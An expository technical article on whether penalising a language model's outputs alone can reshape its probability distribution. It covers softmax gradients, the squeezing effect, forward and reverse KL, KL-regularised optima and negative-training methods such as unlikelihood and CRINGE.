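# Can Negative Feedback Alone Reshape a Language Model's Output Distribution?

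## What it means to penalise a language model's outputs

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. They then adjust it in a second phase, called post-training, so that it answers questions, keeps to a certain manner and declines some requests. Post-training uses positive feedback when the developer supplies good replies and training makes them more likely. It can also use negative feedback, in which a person or a program marks replies as bad and training makes them less likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses both. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the signal about which responses to avoid among the differences between this method and plain training on examples.

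Training usually combines positive and negative feedback, so it is hard to tell what the penalties contribute. A penalty does not specify what the model should produce instead. But a model's probabilities must sum to one, so whatever share of the total (the probability mass) a penalised reply loses must go to other replies. Which replies gain it depends on how the model computes its probabilities.

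### From scores to probabilities

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The neighbour's dog barks all night, so you should" and, for simplicity, that only four tokens can follow: *talk*, *complain*, *move* and *poison*. If their logits are about 4.09, 3.40, 2.20 and 0, the exponentials are about 60, 30, 9 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The harmful continuation is *poison*.

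A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.02. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each make one with a probability of less than 0.00003. Because these products get so small, people who train models work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Penalising a whole reply therefore lowers the log-probability of each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. If a reply advises poisoning the dog, the penalty also applies to harmless words in it such as "the" and "you should".

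### The gradient and its reversal

Training changes a model in small steps along a gradient, the list of numbers that gives how fast some quantity changes as each of its inputs changes. The quantity here is the log-probability of one token, y, and the inputs are the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u))

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) differentiates the two terms of log p(y) with respect to each logit. The derivative of z(y) is 1 for y's own logit and 0 for all the others. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits, with respect to the logit of any token v, is exp(z(v)) divided by that sum, which equals p(v). Subtracting the second derivative from the first gives 1 − p(y) for the chosen token and −p(v) for every other token v.

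Maximum likelihood, the ordinary way to train on examples, follows this gradient upwards. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) compares it with several methods that also lower the probability of bad examples. To do this, they use the same gradient with its sign reversed, called the negative gradient. The penalised token's logit then falls in proportion to 1 − p(y), and every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) puts both cases into one formula, in which the change in each logit is the product of the step size, a score for the sampled output and the gradient above. A positive score rewards the token and a negative one penalises it.

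The table below shows how the four continuations change after a step of size 1 on the logits. The last row shows what happens if we instead delete *poison* and rescale the rest.

| | *talk* | *complain* | *move* | *poison* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Reward *complain* | 0.321 | 0.589 | 0.080 | 0.0097 |
| Penalise *talk* | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
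| Penalise *poison* | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.0023 |
| Delete *poison*, rescale | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.091 | 0 |

Rewarding *complain* nearly doubles its probability, and almost all of the increase comes from *talk*. The probability of the harmful continuation hardly changes, because its logit falls by only 0.01. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes the general point that maximum likelihood pushes down unobserved tokens only implicitly, because probabilities must sum to one. An output that was already rare has little probability to lose, so this effect barely lowers it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, expect the same problem when a developer samples texts from a model, discards those with an unwanted word and trains on the rest. They say the model would probably need a huge dataset to drop the word, since no example ever marks it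 as wrong.

Penalising *talk* raises the probability of all three alternatives, and *complain*, the closest to it in probability, gains most. This is mostly the desired result, but the harmful continuation also gains, from 0.010 to 0.011. The penalty carries no information about which alternatives are good, so penalising a dull reply can make a dangerous one slightly more likely.

### Where the probability goes

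The row for *poison* is unusual. The penalty cuts the probability of this harmful continuation by about three quarters, but *poison* started at only 0.01, and *talk* gains 0.083. About nine tenths of that gain comes from *complain* and *move*, two harmless continuations that no one penalised.

This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. After the penalty on *poison*, that average rise is about 0.45. The logit of *talk* rises by 0.60, so *talk* becomes more likely, while those of *complain* and *move* rise by only 0.30 and 0.09, so both become less likely. RRV and colleagues derive the equivalent rule for small steps, which is that another output gains probability only if its probability plus that of the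 penalised output exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities (0.458 in this example). Every other output meets this condition when the penalised output is the most likely one. When the penalised output is rare, only outputs that are already common can meet it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gradient more favourably, as a soft redistribution that follows the model's existing beliefs. That is a fair description when the penalty falls on a wrong token with high probability, but the freed probability is not shared out in proportion. The *logits* of the other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most and widens its lead. For example, *talk* starts out twice as likely as *complain* and ends 2.7 times as likely. Sharing the freed *probability*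 in proportion would require every remaining logit to rise by the same amount. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the top-ranked candidate always receives the largest logit increase when the penalty falls on some other token, which researchers on preference training call the squeezing effect.

Repeating the penalty makes this worse, removing most of the variety in the model's outputs even though the penalised continuation made up only one in a hundred of them. If training penalises *poison* five times in a row, recomputing the gradient each time, its probability drops to roughly two in a million, leaving *talk* at 0.97, *complain* at 0.026 and *move* at 0.004.

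### Exact removal

The natural standard of comparison is to delete the harmful output and rescale the others, as in the last row of the table. Kim and colleagues define this target for any rule that divides outputs into allowed and forbidden ones, and prove that it has two properties the negative gradient lacks. First, any two allowed outputs keep their ratio, so if one was a hundred times as likely as the other, it still is. Second, among all distributions that produce only allowed outputs, this one is closest to the original model in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, hence the names forward and reverse KL. In the example, with the new distribution placed first, exact removal lies 0.010 from the starting point. The single penalty on *poison* lies 0.019 away, almost twice as far,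 even though it leaves *poison* with some probability.

Exact removal is trivial for single tokens but not for longer texts. One shortcut is to remove the forbidden word from the model's options at every step and rescale the remaining probabilities. This prevents the word from appearing but produces the wrong distribution, as Kim and colleagues explain using the word "malaria". Exact removal makes openings that lead naturally to the word less likely, such as a sentence about mosquitoes and the risk they bring, while the shortcut leaves those openings as common as before. Suppose half of a model's texts open in a way that leads to the forbidden word nine times in ten, and the other half never lead to it. Exact removal cuts the first opening to one text in eleven, while the shortcut leaves it at one in two. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) finds that this mismatch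 is usual, and that common procedures for forcing a model to respect a constraint do not sample from the original model conditioned on that constraint.

A correct but crude procedure is to sample whole texts from the original model and discard any that break the rule. In the dog example, this discards one text in a hundred. For rules that the model seldom satisfies, it can discard nearly all of them. The filtering also happens outside the model, every time someone uses it. Kim and colleagues prove that, under the standard computer science assumption that P ≠ NP, no general method can build the filtered distribution into a model that writes token by token in reasonable time.

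### Why the probability never reaches zero

Softmax never outputs an exact zero, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. Lowering the logit of *poison* by 2.3, with the others fixed, divides its odds by about ten, but the odds never reach zero no matter how many times this is repeated. Kim and colleagues extend this to fine-tuning in general, concluding that any text with some probability before fine-tuning still has some afterward. They say this limit applies to PPO and DPO, two widely used algorithms for training on preferences.

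Decoding rules, the procedures that pick tokens from the probabilities, can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 when testing one of their models. In the dog example before any training, the same threshold would keep *talk*, *complain* and *move*, whose probabilities add up to 0.99, and remove *poison*. Rescaling the remaining probabilities then gives exactly the last row of the table. The rule removes tokens based on how unlikely they are, regardless of harm, so it would keep *poison* if a different prompt raised its probability to 0.2. Anyone who can run the model without the rule also gets the original 0.01 back.

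### Which outputs receive the penalty

In on-policy training, the outputs to penalise come from the model itself. It generates replies, something scores them, and the update uses those scores. Lambert notes that "on-policy" strictly means the replies come from the current version of the model, but people who work on preference training often use the term for replies from a slightly earlier version. In offline training, the replies come from a fixed collection gathered beforehand, perhaps from other models or human writers.

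The choice between on-policy and offline data changes how strongly penalties affect rare outputs. An on-policy run on the dog example would draw *poison* about once in a hundred samples. Each time, the penalty would lower its logit by 0.99, an average of 0.0099 per sample, compared with 0.24 for a penalty on *talk*. (The loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse contains the same product of p and 1 − p, because they write it in terms of the probability rather than its logarithm.) After one penalty, *poison* would appear about once in 430 samples, and after two, about once in 2,000. On-policy penalties therefore become less frequent as they succeed, which limits both the damage to other outputs and how thoroughly the penalised output is removed. An offline dataset can contain any number of copies of *poison*, and each copy lowers the logit at nearly full strength even when the model would almost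 never have produced it. The five penalties in a row above are an offline case.

Many training methods also keep a reference model, a frozen copy from before training began. A penalty, usually based on KL divergence, grows as the trained model moves away from this copy, which limits how far training can change the model. Because the reference model still gives the harmful output some probability, the penalty weakly opposes removing that output.

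### What changing logits directly leaves out

The dog example simplifies training by changing the four logits directly. In practice, a network with a very large number of weights produces the logits, and an update changes those weights, which the model also uses for every other sentence. Tuan and Wang therefore split the gradient into two parts, one from the training objective to the logits and one from the logits back to the weights. Everything above concerns the first part.

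Updating a model's weights can have considerably different effects from adjusting its logits directly. The final layer turns an internal vector into a much longer list of logits, one per vocabulary token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the gradient loses most of its detail when it passes back from the logits to this shorter vector. Typically, no update to the weights can reproduce the change that the gradient would make to the logits directly. A penalty on "poison" in one sentence may therefore also lower the probability of "poison" in a sentence about toadstools, or of a good reply that resembles the bad one. It may also usefully lower the probability of harmful advice that no one penalised.

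For this reason, an experiment with negative feedback can make the penalised output rarer but move its probability to something unacceptable. The drop in the penalised output is the easiest thing to check, and it plainly occurs in the example. The probability there went to *talk*, which is a fine thing to recommend, but a sensible continuation was at the top of the list only by luck, and two other sensible ones lost probability as *talk* gained it.

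It is harder still to tell whether the whole class of bad outputs disappears, because harmful advice can be worded in many ways. Suppose the 0.01 for *poison* is split evenly among ten phrasings, and training penalises one of them once. The probability of that phrasing falls from 0.001 to 0.00023. The other nine fall to about 0.00062 each, so the class as a whole keeps 0.0058, more than half of its original probability. The nine lose probability only because *talk* gains it, and a harmless continuation at 0.001 would have fallen by the same fraction. Training can lower the nine because of their meaning only through the shared weights, and only experiments on real models can measure how far that effect reaches.

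## Comparing likelihood-only training with training that pushes outputs down

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, ran experiments of this kind on methods that learn from human preferences. They sorted the methods by whether training samples new replies from the current model and whether it applies a negative gradient.

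| | Only raises replies | Also pushes replies down |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data (offline) | Pref-FT, offline best-of-N, offline RWR | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh samples (on-policy) | Online best-of-N, online RWR | REINFORCE, PPO |

Pref-FT is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred reply of each pair. Best-of-N trains on the highest-scoring of several samples, and RWR (reward-weighted regression) trains on all of them but gives the high-scoring ones more weight. DPO pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the other reply down, and it pushes less as the gap between them grows relative to the reference model. IPO does the same but aims for a gap of fixed size. REINFORCE and PPO score fresh samples with a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people prefer. They then subtract the average score, so they push down any reply that scores below average, even if it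 is a decent reply.

Every method in the right-hand column also raises the probability of good replies. The comparison is between only raising the probability of good replies and also lowering that of bad ones, so it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of lowering alone.

### When pushing down helped

The simplest experiments were bandit problems, in which a learner makes a choice and immediately receives a score. Here the choice was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its score was the average of the tokens' scores. One scoring rule peaked at token 70, which the starting model seldom produced, and the other peaked at token 20, close to the model's most common choices.

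The cleanest test of the negative gradient compared two versions of best-of-N on a fixed set of samples. The first only raised the log-probability of the best reply to each prompt, while the second also lowered those of the rejected replies. The second did significantly better under both scoring rules and matched IPO. But RWR, which never pushes anything down, came closer to IPO under the token-20 rule. In a simpler bandit with one-token replies, plain best-of-N beat IPO under that rule.

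The added penalty also left the training loss with no lower limit, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. Tajwar and colleagues report that the loss quickly became unstable, which they fixed by penalising a reply only while its probability was above a threshold.

They next trained language models on three artificial tasks where the true score depended only on a reply's length. Min Length rewarded short replies, so the best reply was empty. Mode Length rewarded replies close to the dataset's average length of 203. For Skew Length, they kept the Min Length reward but shortened about 95% of the replies in the preference data, so the data no longer resembled the starting model's replies. DPO clearly beat Pref-FT on Min Length and Skew Length, where good replies were rare at the start, but all the methods performed about equally well on Mode Length, where good replies were already common.

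On-policy sampling, which draws fresh samples more often from the current model, also sped up learning on Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference on Mode Length. Combining it with a negative gradient worked best. On Skew Length, offline DPO stalled at an average length of 11.8, while DPO on fresh samples reached zero. But these two features alone do not predict how a method ranks. PPO has both, yet on Min Length it finished at an average of 20.5, with a large error margin, compared with 1.0 for offline DPO. On-policy RWR, which uses fresh samples but no negative gradient, finished at 65.5.

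The last experiments used realistic chat data. The researchers trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for learning from preferences, and Mistral-7B on the larger UltraFeedback collection. DPO improved the reward score more than Pref-FT in both cases. Preference labels tend to favour replies longer than those in the original training data, so the researchers expected these tasks to resemble the ones where good replies start out rare.

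Pref-FT trained only on the preferred replies, but it also made the dispreferred ones more likely. In the dog example, rewarding one reply lowered the probability of all the others. In a real network, the same weights produce every reply, so raising the probability of one can also raise the probability of similar ones. A developer who trains only on good replies may therefore also make bad replies that resemble them more likely.

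DPO widened the likelihood gap between preferred and dispreferred replies in both runs, but in the Pythia run it made both less likely. The freed probability went to replies outside the dataset, which could be good or bad. In the Mistral run, the preferred replies became more likely. The researchers attribute this to a larger model and to pairs whose replies differed more, such as a GPT-4 reply paired with a GPT-3.5 one. The runs differed in model, data and starting point, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

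These experiments are more useful as history than as a guide to current systems. Both chat models are small by 2026 standards, and the main measure was a reward score, which is weak evidence of how often a model produces harmful replies.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To explain their results, Tajwar and colleagues turned to the two directions of KL divergence. Let q be the target distribution and p the model's:

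Forward KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

Reverse KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Forward KL averages over outputs drawn from the target, so it is large when the model gives very little probability to outputs that are common in the target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs and is large when the model often produces outputs that are rare in the target.

Suppose the target gives *talk* and *complain* 0.495 each and *poison* 0.01, and a very limited model can only choose between two distributions:

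| | *talk* | *complain* | *poison* | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimising forward KL selects the spread-out distribution, which covers both good replies but puts a third of its probability on *poison*. Minimising reverse KL selects the concentrated one, which keeps *poison* rare but gives *complain* almost no probability. A peak in a distribution is called a mode, so forward KL is called mode-covering and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

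The example depends on the model being unable to match the target. If it could, both divergences would reach zero at the same distribution. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the difference still matters during training, because developers usually stop before a model reaches its target. They derive the change that one training step makes to each logit, apart from a constant that softmax ignores:

Forward KL: step size × (q(y) − p(y))

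Reverse KL: step size × p(y) × [log(q(y)/p(y)) + KL(p‖q)]

In the original dog example, the probabilities are 0.60 for *talk*, 0.30 for *complain*, 0.09 for *move* and 0.01 for *poison*. If the target probabilities are 0.10, 0.445, 0.445 and 0.01, a forward step of size 1 raises the logit of *complain* by 0.145 and that of *move* by 0.355, which narrows the gap between them. A reverse step raises them by 0.36 and 0.22, which widens the gap even though their target probabilities are equal. Tajwar and colleagues prove that this widening happens more generally, under certain conditions on the probabilities. They regard it as an advantage, because the model quickly becomes good at producing at least some of the high-scoring replies.

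### What the three lemmas prove

Three lemmas connect the training methods to these two divergences. According to Lemma 6.1, on-policy methods that maximise reward minus a KL penalty also minimise the reverse KL to the best distribution for that objective, and are therefore mode-seeking. The proof assumes, without deriving it, that the on-policy weighted-likelihood methods share this objective.

Lemma 6.3 covers offline methods that only raise the probability of replies. It assumes that the replies come from the reference model and that every weight is zero or positive, with at least one positive weight for each prompt. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the weights and rescaling gives a target distribution, and training minimises the forward KL to that target. If the weights are 1 for allowed replies and 0 for forbidden ones, the target is exact removal, which is the ideal result.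 Training on filtered samples therefore has the ideal target without any negative gradient, although a model trained on a finite dataset may not reach it.

Lemma 6.2 covers negative gradients and has two parts. The first states that for any model there is some set of preferred and dispreferred replies for which training with the penalty widens the gap in log-probability at least as much as training without it. A developer's own dataset may not be such a set. The gap can also widen without the preferred reply becoming more likely. In the dog example, the single penalty on *poison* widens its gap with *complain* by 1.29 but also makes *complain* less likely.

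The second part makes a stronger claim: with the penalty, the preferred reply is at least as likely, and the dispreferred reply at most as likely, as without it. This requires the gradients of the two log-probabilities to have an inner product of zero or less on average, so that a small step that makes one reply more likely does not also make the other more likely.

When training changes the logits directly, the inner product equals the sum of the squares of all the probabilities minus the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred replies. The condition is then essentially the rule that RRV and colleagues derived for when another output gains from a penalty. With *complain* preferred and *talk* dispreferred, the two probabilities add up to 0.90, well above the 0.458 needed. With *poison* dispreferred instead, they add up to only 0.31, and the condition fails. Tajwar and colleagues note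 that some dispreferred reply always satisfies the condition, but a developer who wants to remove a particular harmful reply can't choose a different one.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Lemma 6.1 refers to the best distribution for reward training with a KL penalty, and a short derivation gives its exact form. Let p₀ be the reference model, r(y) the reward for output y, and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

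Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all outputs, so divide it by its sum, Z, and call the result p*:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals −β KL(p‖p*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p*. The best distribution is therefore p*, which is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

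Suppose harmful replies make up 5% of the reference model's probability, and the reward is −1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the harmful share is multiplied by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. After rescaling, it is about 2.4 in a million. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, harmful replies would keep 1.9% of the total.

The probability of every harmless reply grows by the same factor of about 1.05, so the harmless replies keep their proportions. The result is almost identical to exact removal, without the squeezing that the repeated penalties on *poison* caused. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, because Z cancels it. Penalising harmful replies by 1 therefore has the same optimum as rewarding harmless ones by 1. Positive and negative feedback differ here only in how training approaches that optimum and how close it gets. An on-policy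 run would struggle to reach it, because near the optimum it would sample a harmful reply only about once in 420,000 attempts.

This result depends on the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward alone leads to a degenerate distribution, with all the probability on the text or texts that score highest. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. When the only feedback is a penalty for harm, every harmless text ties for the highest score. A model that always answers *talk* then scores as well as one that keeps all three harmless replies in their original proportions. Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL penalty as breaking this tie. It makes training an approximate form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model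 as the prior belief and the reward as the new evidence.

### What decides which modes survive

Language models nonetheless often lose variety during reward training, and researchers commonly blame the mode-seeking reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this explanation relies on models too limited to match their target. A flexible model could reach p* by minimising either divergence, so the first thing to check is whether p* is itself diverse. For any two outputs a and b,

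log(p*(a)/p*(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If two replies are equally likely under the reference model, even a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the replies keep their original probability ratio whatever the value of β. When the rewards and the original probabilities both differ, β can determine which reply ends up more likely. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the better-rewarded mode started out less likely, and the formula predicted that it would overtake the other once β fell below about 0.132. The switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted.

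This undercuts the conclusion in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that the KL penalty prevents collapse. The paper proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the KL-penalised optimum does too. But a reply that is 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival still has some probability, and it would never be sampled in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues also work out the optimum when the penalty itself uses forward KL:

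p(y) = β p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded replies also keep their original ratio under this formula, so switching to forward KL would not by itself make a rare but good answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. The direction of the penalty does matter a great deal for harmful replies. In the example with a harmful share of 0.05 and β at 0.1, this formula leaves a share of about 0.0046, roughly 1,900 times as much as the reverse-KL penalty does. The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes the direction more. Its abstract lists the type of penalty, along with its strength, the reward and the reference model, among the things that define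 the target.

A test on Qwen2.5-3B supports only part of this account. The researchers trained the model to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across many penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs eventually gave a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. But when rewards are equal, the optimum never favours the answer that was less likely under the original model, so it cannot explain any run that settled on 2. The path of training must have mattered in those runs, which is closer to the concern of Tajwar and colleagues.

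GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give larger rewards to good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability, so that all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. Many runs with these adjusted rewards produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Penalizing wrong answers alone could not do this, because it treats all correct answers the same and so leaves their original imbalance in place.

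The older contrast still holds for models that cannot match their target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Training with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02) made 99.6% of outputs valid, but almost all the variety disappeared, and the forward KL from the target reached 5.86. The model of the same kind with the lowest forward KL reached 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. If invalid outputs were harmful, that model's 57% invalid rate would be a very serious problem despite its greater variety.

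Researchers still disagree about the main cause of collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to reverse KL, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, as Korbak and colleagues did. Switching from reverse to forward KL does not seem to be enough. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and two other standard penalties with a new one designed to preserve the reference model's mix of correct answers. Each standard penalty either reduced correctness or moved the model further from that mix.

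## Training chat models on harmful replies alone

In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, every penalty for a bad reply came with a reward for a better one. A developer concerned with safety may have only bad replies, because people can often agree that a chatbot should not have said something even when they disagree about what it should have said. Since 2019, several groups have tried to train chat models on harmful replies alone. Almost all ended up adding something positive to keep the model usable, and that addition largely determined what the model said instead.

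### A list of forbidden sentences

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used small dialogue models trained on Ubuntu technical-support chats, Switchboard telephone calls and OpenSubtitles film dialogue. They wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would make a model give one of them a high probability. When they found one, they lowered the log-probability of the malicious sentence for that input, then raised that of an ordinary reply from the training data. They repeated these two steps until the model no longer gave the malicious sentence a high probability.

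The table shows the hit rates on the training list and on a second list of 500 sentences that training never penalised. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary test conversations, so lower is better.

| | Hits, training list | Hits, second list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 59.5 → 60.4 |
| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 42.8 → 42.9 |
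| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 70.8 → 77.9 |

The penalty therefore affected sentences outside the training list, whereas changing the logits directly could not have. Adding 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list cut the rates on the second list further, to 0%, 2.6% and 6%. But the second list mostly reworded the first (for example, "you are bad" became "you are really bad"), so these results provide little evidence about malicious replies that express a different idea.

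A hit rate of zero also doesn't mean a probability of zero. On Ubuntu, a sentence counted as a hit only if every token in it had a probability above about 1.7%. A sentence with three tokens at 50% and one at 1.6% would not be a hit, yet the model would produce it about once in 500 attempts.

The penalty also affected harmless words. He and Glass found that almost every word of the malicious sentences became less likely, although ideally only the last three words of "i shall take my revenge" would have. Common words in these sentences sometimes became less likely even in ordinary conversation. Exempting a few of them, such as "you" and "are", from the penalty reduced the problem.

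They saw the same thing when they penalised dull replies that a model gave too often, such as "i don't know". Every penalised reply contained the token that ends a sentence, so the model learned to avoid ending sentences and rambled ungrammatically. Reducing the penalty on that token to a tenth fixed this. On Switchboard, the most common reply's share of all replies then fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, close to the 10% in human conversation. The new replies were more varied but not always relevant. For example, when told that some cats were long-haired, the original model replied that it didn't know, and the retrained model replied that it had been in very good shape.

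He and Glass paired each penalty with a step on ordinary data, so the training was not purely negative. Their early experiments showed that the model needed those positive steps to keep its original performance. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) reports separate experiments in which a model trained without the positive steps produced only disfluent text after a few steps of fine-tuning.

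### A penalty that fades

Part of the trouble is that a penalty that minimises log p never finishes. The unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues introduced to stop language models from repeating themselves, avoids this. For a penalised token with probability p, it equals

−log(1 − p)

which falls to zero as p does. To compare the two penalties, consider how hard each pushes on log p. The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and a small change in log p changes p by p times as much. The push is therefore

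p/(1 − p)

whereas minimising log p gives a push of 1 at every probability. Multiplying each push by 1 − p gives the fall in the token's own logit for a step of size 1:

| Probability of the penalised token | Push on log p: minimising log p | Push on log p: unlikelihood | Fall in logit: minimising log p | Fall in logit: unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
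| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the dog example, one unlikelihood step lowers the probability of *poison* only from 0.01 to 0.00986, and it takes about 220 steps to lower it as much as a single plain penalty does. Unlikelihood training therefore gives a stored example of a rare output roughly the weight it would have had in on-policy training, where the model seldom produces that output.

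Both penalties move the logits in the same direction, so unlikelihood also favours *talk* over *complain* and *move*, only more slowly. Fading helps when training includes ordinary data, which soon outweighs the weakening penalty and limits the damage.

The top row of the table shows a disadvantage of unlikelihood: when a harmful reply contains a harmless word to which the model assigns a probability close to 1, unlikelihood lowers that word's logit by 0.95 and the logit of a rare harmful word by only 0.01. Tuan and Wang find that the push becomes extremely large when a good and a bad reply share a word that already has a high probability, and give this as one reason why unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language. They prefer a loss called ExMATE, whose push equals p (here the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities) and so never exceeds 1.

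In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to dialogue, always mixing it with ordinary likelihood training. On a dataset of long answers to questions, they penalised phrases the model had already used in the same answer. The share of repeated phrases fell from 62% to 5.5%, and the answers overlapped more with human ones.

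In one of their results, probability moved from one fault to another. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where a model converses using supplied facts, the share of phrases copied from the context fell from 44% to 23% when they penalised copying, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both faults brought repetition down to 0.9%, but copying fell only to 31%.

Li and colleagues also reduced the overuse of common words by scaling each word's penalty to how far the model's use of it exceeded human use. This cut the share of common words by nine percentage points, to the human level. The loss only lowers the probability of words, but human word frequencies determine when it stops, so they act as a positive target that a list of harmful replies doesn't provide.

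### Giving the freed probability a destination

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, added a destination taken from the model itself. For each token of a bad reply, their method samples an alternative from the model's own most likely tokens. If z⁻ is the logit of the bad token and z⁺ that of the alternative, the loss is

log(1 + exp(z⁻ − z⁺))

One step lowers z⁻ and raises z⁺ by the same amount, p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), so the updates also shrink as the bad token becomes rare. Sampling the alternative also evens out the average rises across the harmless replies. If the bad token is *poison* and the alternatives are the other three, the method picks *talk* most often but raises its logit least each time. On average, the logit of *talk* rises by 0.0099, that of *complain* by 0.0098 and that of *move* by 0.0091. Under unlikelihood, the rises are 0.0061, 0.0030 and 0.0009. Nearly equal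 rises almost preserve the ratios between the harmless replies, which exact removal would preserve fully.

Adolphs and colleagues tested the CRINGE loss on a 400-million-parameter chatbot, combined with ordinary training on good replies. When users wrote something toxic, the original model replied safely 59.4% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 86.7%, and one round of CRINGE raised it to 94.5%. A further round, which trained the model on its own replies after a classifier had labelled them good or bad, raised it to 99.9%. The same classifier did the final scoring, so the model could have learned to score well on that classifier specifically. However, CRINGE also did better when checked with a separate toxicity detector. In ordinary conversation, the overlap between the model's replies and human ones did not fall.

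The method assumes that the model's likely alternatives are acceptable. If the bad token is "poison" and the sampled alternative is "shoot", the loss makes "shoot" more likely.

Zhang and colleagues' Targeted Negative Training (TNT) trains a model to match a target distribution at each position in a text, using forward or reverse KL divergence. The target is the original model's distribution with any unwanted tokens removed, so it is unchanged where no token is unwanted. Someone has to mark the unwanted tokens, but no one has to write a better reply, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the target for the remaining tokens.

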